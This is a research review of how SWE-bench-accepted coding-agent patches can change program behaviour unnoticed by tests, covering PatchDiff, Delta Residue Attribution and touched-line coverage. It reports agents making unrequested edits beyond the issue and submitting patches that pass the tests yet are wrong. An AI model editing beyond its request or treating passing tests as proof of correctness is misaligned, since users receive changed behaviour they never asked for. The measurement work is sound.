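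Of 194,099 notebooks that used scikit-learn, 35% had at least one call vulnerable to a changed default. The share was 21% for pandas and about 0.1% for NumPy. The researchers checked 384 of the matches by hand, and 366 were right. The search compared the text of the calls and did not rerun the notebooks, so the share of scikit-learn notebooks whose results changed may be much lower than 35%.

The researchers found the changes because the maintainers of these libraries had recorded each one in the documentation. An agent that changes a default as a side effect of fixing something else may not record it.

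### Inputs and effects that no test checks

An edit can also sit on a line that every test runs and still change nothing for the inputs they use. Suppose that the agent in the date example, having made read_date return None for empty text, decides that it should return None for any invalid date:

```python
    try:
        return date(int(year), int(month), int(day))
    except ValueError:
        return None
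```

Before this edit, read_date("2024-02-30") raised an error because February has no 30th day. Now the function catches the error and returns None. A program that imports dates from a spreadsheet might previously have stopped at the faulty row, but now it could save a blank without warning. The tests that reach this code all use valid dates, so they run the new "try" line and get the same result as before. The edit as a whole does not meet the second condition, infection, because the program's state never differs in these tests. The last two lines on their own do not meet the reachability condition because no test runs them.

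Swallowed errors can also hide an edit at the propagation stage. If an edit causes a new error and existing code further up the call stack catches it and carries on, the state has changed but the difference may never reach an output.

Some edits meet the first three conditions and pass only because no test checks the affected output. Suppose the agent makes read_date write every input to a log file. Every test of the function now also writes to the log, but the tests compare only the returned dates, so they all pass. The log could fill the disk or collect people's dates of birth.

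The review of breaking changes reports a study of 296 behavioural changes in Java libraries. Of these, 162 altered a return value, 105 altered when or how a function raises an error, and 29 altered internal state or a side effect. Changes that need more than a simple assertion to detect, including some changes to complex return values, made up 36% of the 296 but caused 60 of the 112 related bugs in real programs (54%). This may be because developers' own tests catch more of the simple changes before release.

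A complete test run covers only the tests in one repository. A library's users have their own tests, which sometimes reveal changes that the library's tests miss. Chen, Hassan and colleagues (2020), in *Taming Behavioral Backward Incompatibilities via Cross-Project Testing and Analysis*, ran client projects' tests against new versions of Java libraries. They found 97 bugs caused by changed behaviour, 19 of them confirmed as previously unknown. *BreakGuard* (2026) cites Raj and Costa's finding that open-source libraries lack tests for many of the calls their clients depend on. SWE-bench does not run client projects' tests, so an agent working on one of its libraries could break such a call and still pass all of the benchmark's tests.

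### Documentation, configuration and dependencies

Edits to comments and most documentation files fail at reachability, because Python never executes those parts. An agent could rewrite the instructions for dayfirst to describe the opposite of what the setting does, and every test of read_date would pass. Projects that test their documentation are an exception. Python's doctest tool, for instance, runs the examples in the text and compares the results with those printed there. If the agent changed the expected date in such an example and the benchmark ran that example, the test would fail.

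A configuration change can affect a test only if something reads the configuration during the run. Changing which database a live website uses may have no effect on tests that use a temporary database. The test runner's own settings, however, can affect every test. For example, one added line in pytest's settings can turn every warning into an error, so tests that used to pass with a warning would fail.

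When an agent edits the required versions of a project's dependencies (the outside packages it needs), only a text file changes until something reinstalls the packages. If the container keeps the versions it already had, the tests run the same code as before. *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. It loosens a requirement from one exact version to "this version or later", builds both environments separately, and checks that the installed package changed before interpreting the test results. Without that check, a passing test could mean that the new version is harmless or that it was never installed.

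If the version does change, the project's tests may still miss the effects. In *Can We Trust Tests To Automate Dependency Updates?*, Hejderup and Gousios (2021) studied 521 well-tested Java projects. The tests covered 58% of the calls to direct dependencies and 20% of the calls to indirect ones (the packages that direct dependencies use). The researchers then planted more than a million simple bugs in the dependencies of 262 of the projects. The tests detected 47% of the bugs in direct dependencies and 35% of those in indirect ones. The researchers planted the bugs in functions that the tests execute, so most of the misses can't be explained by tests not reaching the code.

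Real dependency updates cause test failures far less often than planted bugs do. *Client–Library Compatibility Testing with API Interaction Snapshots* (2025) cites a study of 8,086 Java packages in which updating dependencies to their latest versions caused test failures in only 2.3% of cases. Weak tests partly explain the low figure, but many updates probably changed nothing that the package used.

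Tools that compare versions without running them can find some changes that tests miss. Hejderup and Gousios's tool, Uppdatera, looks for changed functions that a project might call. It detected 74% of the planted bugs in direct dependencies, but it also raises false alarms because it can flag harmless reorganization of the code. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) notes that Sembid, another such tool, misses changes that only a running program triggers.

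### How PatchDiff finds a difference

These studies explain how a change in behaviour can get past the tests, but not how often it happens in patches that SWE-bench accepts. Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find out. For each accepted agent patch, it tries to produce a new test that passes with either the agent patch or the developer patch but fails with the other.

In the date example, a test that expects read_date("05/03/2024") to return 3 May would do this. PatchDiff looks for tests like this in five steps:

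1. It traces calls. PatchDiff skips any agent patch that matches the developer patch apart from comments. For the rest, it runs all the project's test files with each patch and records every chain of calls that leads from a test to a function that either patch modified. The first function in the chain that is not part of the tests becomes a target. If there are more than ten targets, PatchDiff keeps the ten with the shortest chains.
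2. It collects the code that a test writer would need. This includes the target function, the functions along the chain and the existing tests that call them.
3. It asks a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare the two patches and write a test file for one target at a time. The tests should pass under one patch and fail under the other. PatchDiff requests ten answers for each target.
4. It tries to repair tests that don't work. If a test file does not separate the patches and some of its tests fail under both, the model gets the results and up to two chances to correct the file so that it passes with the developer patch.
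5. It filters the results. PatchDiff removes tests that reach the modified code through some function other than a target. It then runs each remaining test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test if it passes every time with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

The last rule removes many unstable tests but not all. Suppose a test fails at random in 5% of runs, whichever patch is applied. The chance that it passes all 20 runs with one patch and fails at least once with the other is 2 × 0.95²⁰ × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 46%. Requiring the test to fail all 20 runs with one patch would have been safer, but it would have discarded real differences that appear only in some runs.

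PatchDiff also depends on the developers' tests to find its targets. If no test calls a modified function, directly or through other functions, PatchDiff has no call chain to record and writes no test for that function. It can reveal a new default in a function that the tests already call, or changed behaviour on an unusual input that they don't cover. It has nothing to test in a documentation file.

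### What it found in the accepted patches

Wang and colleagues ran PatchDiff on the 877 accepted patches they had rerun against every test file, and it found a difference in 260 (29.6%). The share was similar for all three tools, from 27.2% for OpenHands to 32.2% for Learn-by-interact. Of the 260 patches, 215 had passed the full run of the developers' tests and only 45 had failed.

On 133 patches whose tasks use a recent version of Python, PatchDiff found differences in 56, while two general test-writing tools, Pynguin and CoverUp, found none. The gap mostly reflects how hard it is to run such tools on these projects. Pynguin often crashed and produced tests for only three of the patches, and CoverUp produced tests for 40.

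The researchers then inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They broke each patch into individual behaviour changes, such as handling one special input, and matched these with the changes in the developer patch. Edits that only reorganized the code didn't count. Finally, they sorted each patch by the change that caused the difference in the test.

| What caused the difference | Patches | Example |
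|---|---|---|
| Both patches make the change, but in different ways | 36 (46.8%) | sympy-23262: the patches treat an empty tuple (a type of list) differently |
| The agent patch adds a change | 21 (27.3%) | sympy-14711: only the agent patch adds handling for the input 0 in the function _check_vector |
| The patches have no change in common | 16 (20.8%) | django-12858: the agent patch alters a class, while the developer patch alters the condition for reporting an error |
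| The agent patch lacks a change | 4 (5.2%) | matplotlib-22719: both patches alter the function convert, but only the developer patch alters update |

Additions were therefore about five times as common as omissions. Of the 21 additions, 13 handled more situations than the developer patch did, for instance by adding safety checks. The swallowed error in read_date would belong in this group. The other eight changed existing logic that the developer had left alone.

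The researchers sorted the patches by comparing them with the developer patch, not with the issue, so an added change may still have been requested. For example, if the issue asks for two things and the developer did only one, an agent that does both has added a requested change. If the agent and the developer make the same unrequested edit, PatchDiff finds no difference. The 56 patches outside the 27.3% may also contain additions, because the table lists only the change that caused the difference the test revealed.

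### Which of the differences were errors

The researchers also judged whether each of the 77 patches met the issue's requirements without breaking anything. They found 22 certainly incorrect (28.6%) and 4 certainly correct (5.2%). They could not decide about the remaining 51 (66.2%), usually because the issue did not specify the detail on which the patches differed.

The task matplotlib-25311 is one of the undecided cases. The issue is about an error that occurs when a user saves a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects in files. A figure has an attribute called canvas, which pickle could not store. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out and sets it to None when the user loads the figure again. With the developer patch, the canvas is still available after loading. The only request in the issue is to fix the error, and it does not mention the canvas after loading, so one can't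 tell from it whether CodeStory's patch is acceptable.

Two of the four correct patches differed from the developer patch only because the developer had made a change that did not help resolve the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff had used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour. In sympy-23262, the agent patch may be better than the developer patch. According to Wang and colleagues, the developer patch always adds a comma before the closing bracket when it writes out a tuple, while the agent patch adds one only if the tuple contains something. The developer patch would therefore turn an empty tuple into "(,)", which is not valid Python.

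Of the 22 incorrect patches, 11 made the requested change but broke existing behaviour, and six fixed only some of the issue's cases. Three fixed the issue but also made an unrelated change, and two contained plain coding mistakes, such as the undefined SympifyError. Running every test file would have caught half of the 22.

The task sympy-22714 shows how a fix can break existing behaviour. In sympy, Point2D creates a point from two coordinates and rejects imaginary ones. A user reported that it also rejected the point (1, 2) when sympy's automatic simplification of expressions, called evaluation, was off. In that mode, the function that extracts a number's imaginary part returned a value that Python treats as true, even for real numbers. The developer patch rejects a coordinate only if its imaginary part is definitely not zero. CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off, so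 Point2D accepts the user's point but also accepts imaginary coordinates, which it should reject. PatchDiff generated a test that passes only if creating a point with an imaginary coordinate raises an error when evaluation is off.

CodeStory's patch is a faulty fix. The user asked for a change to how this check behaves, and CodeStory changed it too broadly. Reverting the edit would also remove the fix, because they are the same change.

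In the task django-15104, Django crashed when it tried to remove the key "to" from a dictionary that did not contain it. Learn-by-interact's patch fixes the bug by making the removal safe, but it also repeats a nearby line, fields_def.append(deconstruction), so the program now adds the same item to a list twice. Nobody asked for the second copy, and the fix doesn't need it. The patch passed the task tests, so their results did not depend on the duplicates.

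Wang and colleagues attribute 8 of the 22 incorrect patches to faulty additions. So 8 of the 21 patches with an added change were certainly wrong (38%), compared with 14 of the other 56 (25%). With so few patches, the gap could be due to chance, but the researchers still advise people who use or maintain the benchmark to look more closely at patches that add changes.

### How far the figures reach

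If the 77 patches are typical of the 260, about 74 of the 260 are incorrect. Another 23 patches failed the full test run although PatchDiff found no difference, for a total of about 97 of 877, or 11%. Excluding them would lower the three tools' resolve rates by an average of 6.4 percentage points. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points for a sample of this size, so the true share could plausibly be between 8% and 14%. It could be higher still, because the estimate counts none of the undecided patches as incorrect.

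The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how often unrequested edits cause harm. Three of the 77 patches were incorrect because of a change unrelated to the issue, as in django-15104, which scales up to about 10 of the 877 accepted patches, or 1%. Counting all eight faulty additions gives about 27 patches, or 3%, though some of these may have been clumsy attempts at the fix. Both figures leave out harmless unrequested edits, undecided cases and changes in functions that no test runs.

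One researcher did most of the sorting and judging and consulted a second in doubtful cases. It takes judgement to decide which edits form a single change and which changes match one in the developer patch, so another reader might have decided some cases differently.

A patch can differ from the developer's and still be correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers check repairs, makes the same point about all methods that use a reference solution. Two patches can return different but acceptable results, or handle an input differently when the requirements don't cover it. A benchmark that rejected all 260 patches would have rejected at least some correct ones. The review recommends that studies report the differences a tool finds separately from the judgement that a patch is wrong, and keep uncertain cases in the results.

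The three tools also date from late 2024. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) had two language models read resolved SWE-bench patches and look for functional discrepancies. Both flagged at least one in 57% of the patches. The share was above half for every AI model whose patches they read, and higher for more recently released ones. Standard behaviour and unusual inputs were each affected in about a third of the patches. Unlike PatchDiff, the two models did not have to back up a discrepancy with a failing test, so the rise from 29.6% to 57% can't be read as a trend.

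## Removing each edit and rerunning the tests

PatchDiff can show that an agent's patch behaves differently from the developer's, but not which of the agent's edits are needed to pass the benchmark's tests. Removing a single edit and rerunning the task's tests shows whether they still pass without it. Goel and colleagues did this for every edit in 7,660 resolved patches. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution, finds the edits that aren't needed to pass the tests (the residue) and traces each one to the step in which the agent wrote it (the attribution).

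Coding agents usually write larger patches than developers do, and many people take the extra size as evidence that agents over-edit, meaning that they change more than the task requires. The study was designed to check this belief.

### Larger patches as a sign of over-editing

Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, compared the patches of 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with the developer patches for the same tasks. For each resolved task, they divided the number of lines the system added or deleted by the developer's number. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers did, and the median system changed 122% more.

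This comparison puts agents at a disadvantage because the developer patch excludes the developer's tests, while an agent patch includes every test and bug-reproduction script the agent left behind. In four of the 28 systems, patches were on average more than 1,000% larger than the developers', and between 79% and 100% of their resolved patches contained such files. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that patch size overstates how much these systems changed the program, and that developer patches may not be as small as possible.

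They also found signs that added tests did not account for all of the growth. The median system's patches added 44% more cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a piece of code. In another experiment, they trained a model to shorten the patches of four systems. The average excess over the developer patch fell from 242% to 4%, while the number of tasks each system resolved changed by between −4 and +24. Passing the tests therefore required little of the extra material, though much of it may have been tests and scripts.

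The evidence of over-editing is clearer when researchers know the smallest possible fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, took 400 short Python functions and planted one or two small bugs in each, so that undoing the bugs is the minimal repair. They measured how far a model went beyond it:

excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version)

Here d is the number of tokens (names, symbols and other units of code) one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. The average excess was 0.195. In one function that needed a one-line change, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to check the inputs, convert data types and resample a curve. Its version and the one-line fix passed the same five tests.

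Asking the models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess to 0.131. One person then checked 100 of the repairs with a large excess and found unnecessary edits in 82% of the cases clear enough to judge. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) similarly reports that leading models passed the tests more than 76% of the time, but that less than 45% of their edits were necessary, even when the researchers had told them to change as little as possible.

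These results come mostly from small, artificial repairs. Zhu and colleagues used functions with about ten executable lines on average, and no minimal repair changes more than two lines. Nobody knows the smallest fix for a typical SWE-bench issue, and the developer patch can't be used as a substitute because developers often change more than the issue requires. Goel and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each patch against smaller versions of itself.

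### How the method works

Delta Residue Attribution has four steps:

1. It repeats the agent's edits in order on the original files and records which step last wrote each line. If the result doesn't match the submitted patch exactly, the patch is left out of the study. On SWE-bench Verified, 96.7% of resolved attempts matched.
2. It splits the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file, and the method merges two runs if at most one unchanged line separates them. A new or deleted file is a single block.
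3. It sorts the blocks into code, tests, documentation, configuration, and changes to comments or formatting.
4. It restores the original lines of one block, keeps the rest of the patch, and reruns the task tests. If a test fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded. The method then puts the block back and moves on to the next.

Write S for the program with the whole agent patch applied, and S − u for the same program with block u reverted. Let O be 1 if a program passes all the task tests and 0 otherwise. Then:

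n(u) = 1 − O(S − u)

necessity precision = (sum of n(u) over all blocks) ÷ (number of blocks)

n(u) is 1 if block u is needed and 0 if it isn't, and necessity precision is the share of blocks that are needed. If a patch has four blocks and three are needed to pass the tests, its necessity precision is 0.75.

The main results count only code blocks. SWE-bench resets test files before grading, so reverting an agent's edit to a test almost never affects the result. Counting every kind of block would lower the average from 0.887 to 0.472, and a model's score would mostly depend on how many tests it wrote.

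The date example shows how the split into blocks affects the score. Suppose the agent leaves out the new separator, so that its patch passes. The patch still contains the two-line fix and four unrequested edits: the new default for dayfirst, the rewritten two-digit years, the unused file and the line that trims the "Z". These five changes form only three blocks, because the new default, the fix and the trimming line are on consecutive lines, starting with the first line of read_date.

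Reverting this first block removes the fix, so the fail-to-pass test fails and the block counts as needed. The tests still pass without the two-digit years or the unused file, so only one of the three blocks counts as needed and the necessity precision is 1/3. The new default and the trimming line count as needed only because they are next to the fix, in the same block.

When all of an agent's code changes form one block, reverting it brings back the original bug, so the patch scores 1 whatever else the block contains. More than half of the agent patches on SWE-bench Verified have only one code block.

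### Why reverting blocks one at a time can mislead

The method adapts delta debugging, a technique for finding which parts of an input make a program fail. Zeller used it in *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* to reduce an 896-line web page that crashed the Mozilla browser to the single line responsible. He calls a result 1-minimal if removing any one piece makes the failure disappear. Goel and colleagues reverse the goal and look for the pieces a patch needs in order to pass the tests. A patch with a necessity precision of 1 is 1-minimal, because removing any one block makes a test fail.

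A 1-minimal patch is not always the smallest that works, because the tests might still pass with two blocks removed together even if they fail when either is removed alone. Checking every combination of n blocks would take up to 2ⁿ test runs, or over a million for 20 blocks. Reverting the 20 blocks one at a time takes only 20 runs, but it gives the wrong answer when blocks depend on each other.

Suppose the agent fixes the crash in read_date("") twice, with a check at the top of the function and a handler further down that catches the error caused by empty text. If either block is removed, the other still prevents the crash, so the tests still pass. Both blocks therefore count as unneeded and the patch scores 0, although removing both would bring back the crash.

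Reverting blocks one at a time can also make an unneeded block look necessary. Suppose the agent writes a new function that logs dates, and in a separate block adds a call to it from read_date. The tests still pass after reverting only the call, but after reverting only the function, the call raises an error and a test fails. The function therefore counts as needed, even though the agent could have left out both blocks. Zeller (1999) describes related problems in searching for the code change behind a failure. Several changes may cause the failure only in combination, and some combinations don't produce a testable program.

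Duplicate fixes seem to be rare. Goel and colleagues took 2,717 blocks that had each counted as unneeded when removed alone, under a stricter standard that adds tests of behaviour, and removed them all at once. After the removal, 6,710 of the 6,724 patches still met that standard.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on edits that can be removed only after others are gone. Its tool first tries to remove everything the agent wrote between two test runs, then everything in one file, and finally single edits. It keeps each removal if the tests still pass. One version repeats each stage until it can remove nothing more, while a faster version goes through each stage once. On repairs to the Linux kernel, both versions produced the same patch in 96.4% of cases, so repeating the search rarely helped. However, removing edits in groups had probably already dealt with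 many of the edits that depended on each other.

Neither check reveals unneeded edits that share a block with a needed one. The method would have to split the patch into smaller pieces to find them.

### Agents compared with developers

Goel and colleagues studied 18 models from four providers, all running in GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. They analysed 6,728 patches on SWE-bench Verified and 932 on DeepSWE, and graded the developer patches in the same way.

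On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, close to what Luo and colleagues found. Without test files, the ratio was 1.09. For code alone it was 0.86, so the median model changed less code than the developers. The agents' extra edits, which include all test edits as well as the unneeded blocks, were 61% tests, 21% code, 13% documentation, and 5% comments or formatting.

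Judged by the task tests, the code that agents wrote was also at least as necessary as the developers', with a mean necessity precision of 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Of the 18 models, eleven scored significantly higher than developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored significantly lower. The choice of coding agent hardly affected these results. When the researchers compared some of the same models in other agents, the averages differed by at most 0.016.

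DeepSWE better supports the idea that larger patches contain unneeded code. Its tasks require new features, and 58% of the extra edits on those tasks were code. Even so, agents and developers had nearly the same necessity precision, 0.797 and 0.785.

On SWE-bench Verified, a mean of 0.887 implies that an average of 11% of a patch's code blocks are unneeded. Yet the study found 3,987 unneeded blocks among about 15,190, which is 26%. Both figures are correct. The 11% gives every patch the same weight, whereas the 26% gives every block the same weight, so patches with many blocks count for more. One can see the effect by separating the patches that have only one code block (four patches are missing from this breakdown):

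| Agent patches | Number of patches | Code blocks | Unneeded code blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code block | 3,781 | 3,781 | 0 |
| Two or more code blocks | 2,943 | About 11,410 | About 3,987 (35%) |
| All | 6,724 | About 15,190 | About 3,987 (26%) |

The 3,781 patches in the first row all score 1 by definition, which raises the average. The patches in the second row average about 0.74. Because a block can be one line or a whole file, neither 11% nor 26% is the share of an agent's lines that are unneeded.

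For developers, the pooled share of unneeded blocks is 33% (434 of 1,317). The task tests don't check everything that a developer patch changes, so a block counted as unneeded may still serve a purpose. For example, if a developer fixes three related cases but tests only one, the code for the other two may count as unneeded.

Whether the tests needed a block still helped predict whether it was outside every function the developer had touched, while the block's size predicted this no better than chance. About 43% of the agents' unneeded blocks were outside those functions, compared with roughly 9% of the needed blocks.

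### What the unneeded blocks do

To test whether the unneeded blocks affect the program, Goel and colleagues used behaviour probes modelled on the PatchDiff tests of Wang and colleagues. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, read the issue and the change that reverting the block would make, but not the task tests or the developer patch. It then wrote the probes, which are short scripts that call the affected code and print the results. The researchers ran each probe on three versions of the project: with the full agent patch, with that patch minus the block, and with the developer patch.

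If the first two versions print different results, the block changes the program's behaviour. The third version's output then shows which of the two is closer to the developer's program. In the date example, a probe for two-digit years might call read_date("05/03/60"). The agent's version returns a date in 1960, while the version without the block and the developer's version both return a date in 2060.

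The researchers could probe 3,559 of the 3,987 unneeded agent blocks:

| Result of the probes | Blocks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's program behaves like the agent patch without the block | 1,586 | 44.6% |
| The developer's program behaves like the full agent patch | 1,263 | 35.5% |
| The block has no visible effect | 408 | 11.5% |
| The developer's program behaves like neither version | 169 | 4.7% |
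| Different probes point in different directions | 133 | 3.7% |

In total, 89% of the blocks changed behaviour, for instance by raising or hiding an error on an input close to the tested ones. All of them come from patches that passed every task test. The 1,586 blocks in the first row average about one for every four patches, though some patches contain several.

Goel and colleagues label these 1,586 blocks "unrequested" changes. But like PatchDiff, they compare against the developer patch, not the issue, so the issue may have asked for some of these changes. For the same reason, some of the 1,263 blocks that match the developer's behaviour may go beyond the issue.

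The 408 blocks without a visible effect are also uncertain, since a different input might have revealed one. As a check, the researchers probed 112 agent blocks that were needed to pass the task tests and found a change in all of them. Those were probably easier cases, because each block was already known to affect a test result. When two models probed the same sample of 388 blocks, GPT-6.1 Sol found a change in behaviour in 89% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 81%.

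### How the probes reverse the comparison

The probes allow a broader definition of "needed", which also covers code that the task tests overlook. Under this definition, a block is needed if a task test fails without it or if it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer patch. Agents do worse than developers by this standard:

| A block counts as needed if... | Agents | Developers | Difference in percentage points |
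|---|---|---|---|
| a task test fails without it | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 |
| a task test fails without it, or it changes behaviour as the developer patch does | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 |
| a task test fails without it, or it changes behaviour in any way | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 |

The fall from +2.3 to −4.5 follows partly from the definition. A developer's block is part of the developer patch, so any change it makes to behaviour matches the patch. It therefore counts as needed if it has any visible effect, even if nobody asked for it. This rule reclassified 363 of the 432 probed developer blocks (84%) as needed. An agent's block is reclassified only if it happens to match the developer's choice, which was true of 35%.

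The definition in the last row treats both sides alike, and agents do slightly better under it. But it is so broad that it would count any change that has some effect as needed, even a harmful one like the reversed default for dayfirst.

Whether agents over-edit more than developers depends on the standard. Agents write slightly less code that can be removed without failing the tests, and slightly less code that has no visible effect. But they also make many behaviour changes that the developers didn't. To find out how many of these were unrequested, someone would have to read the issues, and Goel and colleagues have not yet had people label the blocks.

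### Where the unneeded code comes from

Mathai and colleagues blame unnecessary edits on the way agents search for a solution. An agent tries something, runs the tests, tries something else, and doesn't clean up after the tests pass. In one repair to the Linux kernel, an agent changed 21 lines over three rounds of editing and testing, but only three of those lines were necessary. Across four agents, TRIM could shorten such patches by 17.9% to 32.9%.

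Before the main study, Goel and colleagues registered the hypothesis that at least 40% of unneeded edits would come from debugging, which includes exploring the code, reproducing the bug and trying out ideas. For code, only 4% did (154 of 3,987 blocks). Another 83% came from steps in which the agent wrote what it presented as its solution, and 11% came from later revisions of that solution.

The two studies may be describing some of the same edits differently. In Goel and colleagues' study, a language model classified each of the agent's steps, and it may have counted an early, unsuccessful attempt as part of the fix. Mathai and colleagues would call the same edit a leftover of the search. They also worked mainly on security bugs in the Linux kernel, written in C, whereas SWE-bench Verified is all Python.

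Still, leftovers from failed attempts can't explain most of the unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified. Code from an agent's first fix was unneeded 25% of the time, compared with 29% for code from revisions, and most of the unneeded code was already there when the agent's own tests first passed. Typical unneeded code is more like the trimmed "Z" in the date example, which the agent added along with the fix, than a forgotten debugging message.

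### Necessity and benchmark scores

A model's resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified is almost unrelated to how much unneeded code it writes. Across the 18 models, the rank correlation between resolve rate and necessity precision was −0.10, where 0 means no relation and −1 means exactly opposite rankings. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash resolved similar shares of tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per resolved task, compared with 0.34 for Claude.

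On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59 across 17 models, so models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. The correlation was still −0.52 after the researchers adjusted for which tasks each model had solved, so it doesn't seem to be mainly a result of stronger models solving harder tasks. Stronger models may over-edit more when they build features. They may also implement more of a requested feature than the tests check, which would lower their score without any over-editing. The researchers had no behaviour probes for DeepSWE to separate these explanations.

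They recommend that benchmarks report necessity precision alongside the resolve rate, with the necessity precision of developer patches for comparison. This comparison matters because the tests differ so much between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, developer patches had a mean necessity precision of 0.48 to 0.50, so on average no more than half of the code blocks in a developer patch were needed to pass the tests.

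Goel and colleagues could analyse only two models there. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.609, compared with 0.499 for developers on the same tasks, and GPT-5.3 Codex scored 0.597, compared with 0.481. About 40% of the models' code blocks were not needed to pass the tests, but neither were about half of the developers', so it is doubtful that these scores show heavy over-editing by the models. Scoring higher than the developers doesn't show that the models kept to the request either, because the developers' own scores were so low.

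## Measuring which of the agent's lines the tests execute

Reverting a block and rerunning the tests shows whether they pass without it. If they do, either a test runs the block but doesn't detect the reversion, or no test runs the block. Touched-line coverage, the share of executable touched lines that the task tests execute, distinguishes these two cases.

Measuring coverage also takes far fewer test runs. Goel and colleagues split 6,728 patches into 30,265 blocks and needed a run for nearly every block. Coverage needs only a few runs per patch, because a tool records every line the tests execute.

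Low coverage of the agent's lines shows where the tests had almost no chance of detecting a change. It doesn't mean that the agent went beyond the request. Goel and colleagues point out that coverage conflates "executed by tests" with "required by the task".

### How to measure it

Write E for the set of executable touched lines in an agent patch, and R for the set of lines that the task tests run. Then:

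touched-line coverage = (number of lines in both E and R) ÷ (number of lines in E)

A line that the agent modified counts once, in its new form. A line that the agent deleted without replacing it has no new form, so it counts in its old form. The measurement has five steps:

1. Sort the changes. Edits to tests, documentation, configuration and comments go on a separate list, because line coverage has nothing to say about them. New code files stay in the measurement but also get their own figure.
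2. List the executable touched lines by static analysis, which means reading the source code without running it.
3. Run the fail-to-pass tests on the patched code with a coverage tool, then do the same with the pass-to-pass tests. The tool records which lines Python executes.
4. If the agent deleted lines, run the tests on the original code too, and check which of the deleted lines they execute.
5. Divide, and report the result for each set of tests and for both together.

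*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the second step that works for Python, JavaScript, Go and TypeScript. The tool, also called SWE-ABS, writes stronger tests for benchmark tasks. It splits the source code into statements and leaves out comments, blank lines and docstrings (descriptions written inside the code). When a statement runs over several lines, a change to any of them counts as a change to its first line.

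SWE-ABS also ignores most changes outside functions and classes, such as new imports and simple assignments, because its developers consider them insignificant. That rule would be a mistake for detecting unrequested edits, because an agent that changes a time limit from 30 seconds to 300 in one such assignment may affect the whole program.

Deleted lines need the fourth step because they no longer exist in the patched code. Suppose an agent deletes the four lines of read_date that handle two-digit years, starting with "if len(year) == 2". The patch adds no lines, so coverage of added lines alone would be undefined. On the original code, the tests run the "if" line but none of the three lines inside the branch, so the coverage is 1 of 4. All four tests would still pass after the deletion, although read_date("05/03/24") would return a date in the year 24.

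The fail-to-pass tests are less useful for this step because they fail on the original code by definition, and may stop before they reach a line that the agent deleted.

### The date example line by line

Suppose again that the agent leaves out the new separator, so its patch counts as resolved. The patch still contains the two-line fix and four unrequested edits. If every line of the unused file is executable, the count is as follows:

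| Change | Executable touched lines | Run by the fail-to-pass test | Run by the pass-to-pass tests | Run by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-line fix | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| New default for dayfirst | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimming the "Z" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-digit years | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unused file | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The tests execute 4 of the 19 touched lines, or 21%. Excluding the new file, they execute 4 of 7, or 57%. Reporting both figures makes sense because one long unused file can have more lines than the rest of the patch.

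In the fail-to-pass test, read_date returns at the fix, so the test doesn't run the trimming line. The pass-to-pass tests run the fix's check for empty text but not the line that returns None. Neither set of tests runs the three lines for two-digit years, out of the seven lines in read_date.

### Where a coverage report can mislead

The new default for dayfirst counts as one of the four executed lines only because Python runs that line when it loads the file. The report would count the line as executed even if no test called read_date. Python also runs imports, the first lines of classes, and assignments outside functions when it loads a file.

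To separate these lines, one can load the test files under the coverage tool without running any tests and note which touched lines count as executed. In the example, only the new default does. The tests themselves then run 3 of the 19 lines (16%), or 3 of 7 (43%) if the new file is left out of the count. A line that runs only on loading may still have a proper test. For example, a test that compares a constant with its expected value will fail when an agent changes the constant.

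A file that nothing imports causes the opposite problem. Coverage tools collect data while code runs, so they have none for a file that Python never loads. Depending on its settings, the tool may leave the file out of the report instead of listing it with 0%. The example's reported coverage would then rise from 21% to 57% without any warning. Listing the patch's executable lines before running the tests prevents this, because the file's 12 lines stay in the total whether or not the report includes the file.

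Some tests start the program as a separate process, as a user would from the command line. Unless the coverage tool is set up to measure the new process, it reports the lines run there as unexecuted.

In rare cases, a line that no test runs can still make a test fail. If any line in a Python function assigns a value to a name, Python treats that name as a local variable throughout the function, even if the assignment never runs. Suppose the agent's new lines for two-digit years stored their result in a variable called date. In the last line of read_date, date would then refer to that local variable instead of the date type that the file imports. Every call with a four-digit year would raise an error there, and two of the pass-to-pass tests would fail.

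### ExcessCode

*Can It Edit?* (Cassano, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar measure to estimate how much unnecessary code a model writes. Its benchmark, CanItEdit, has 105 Python editing tasks that eight programmers wrote by hand. In each task, a model gets a piece of code, about 43 lines long on average, and an instruction for changing it. Hidden tests check the answer. For answers that pass, the researchers calculated ExcessCode, the share of changed lines that no test executes.

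Unexecuted lines are a better sign of excess in CanItEdit than in SWE-bench. An automatic check ensured that CanItEdit's tests execute every line of each reference solution, so each task can be solved without lines that the tests never run. SWE-bench has no such guarantee. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu and colleagues name coverage gaps, where tests miss code that the developer patch affects, as one of SWE-bench's two systematic weaknesses.

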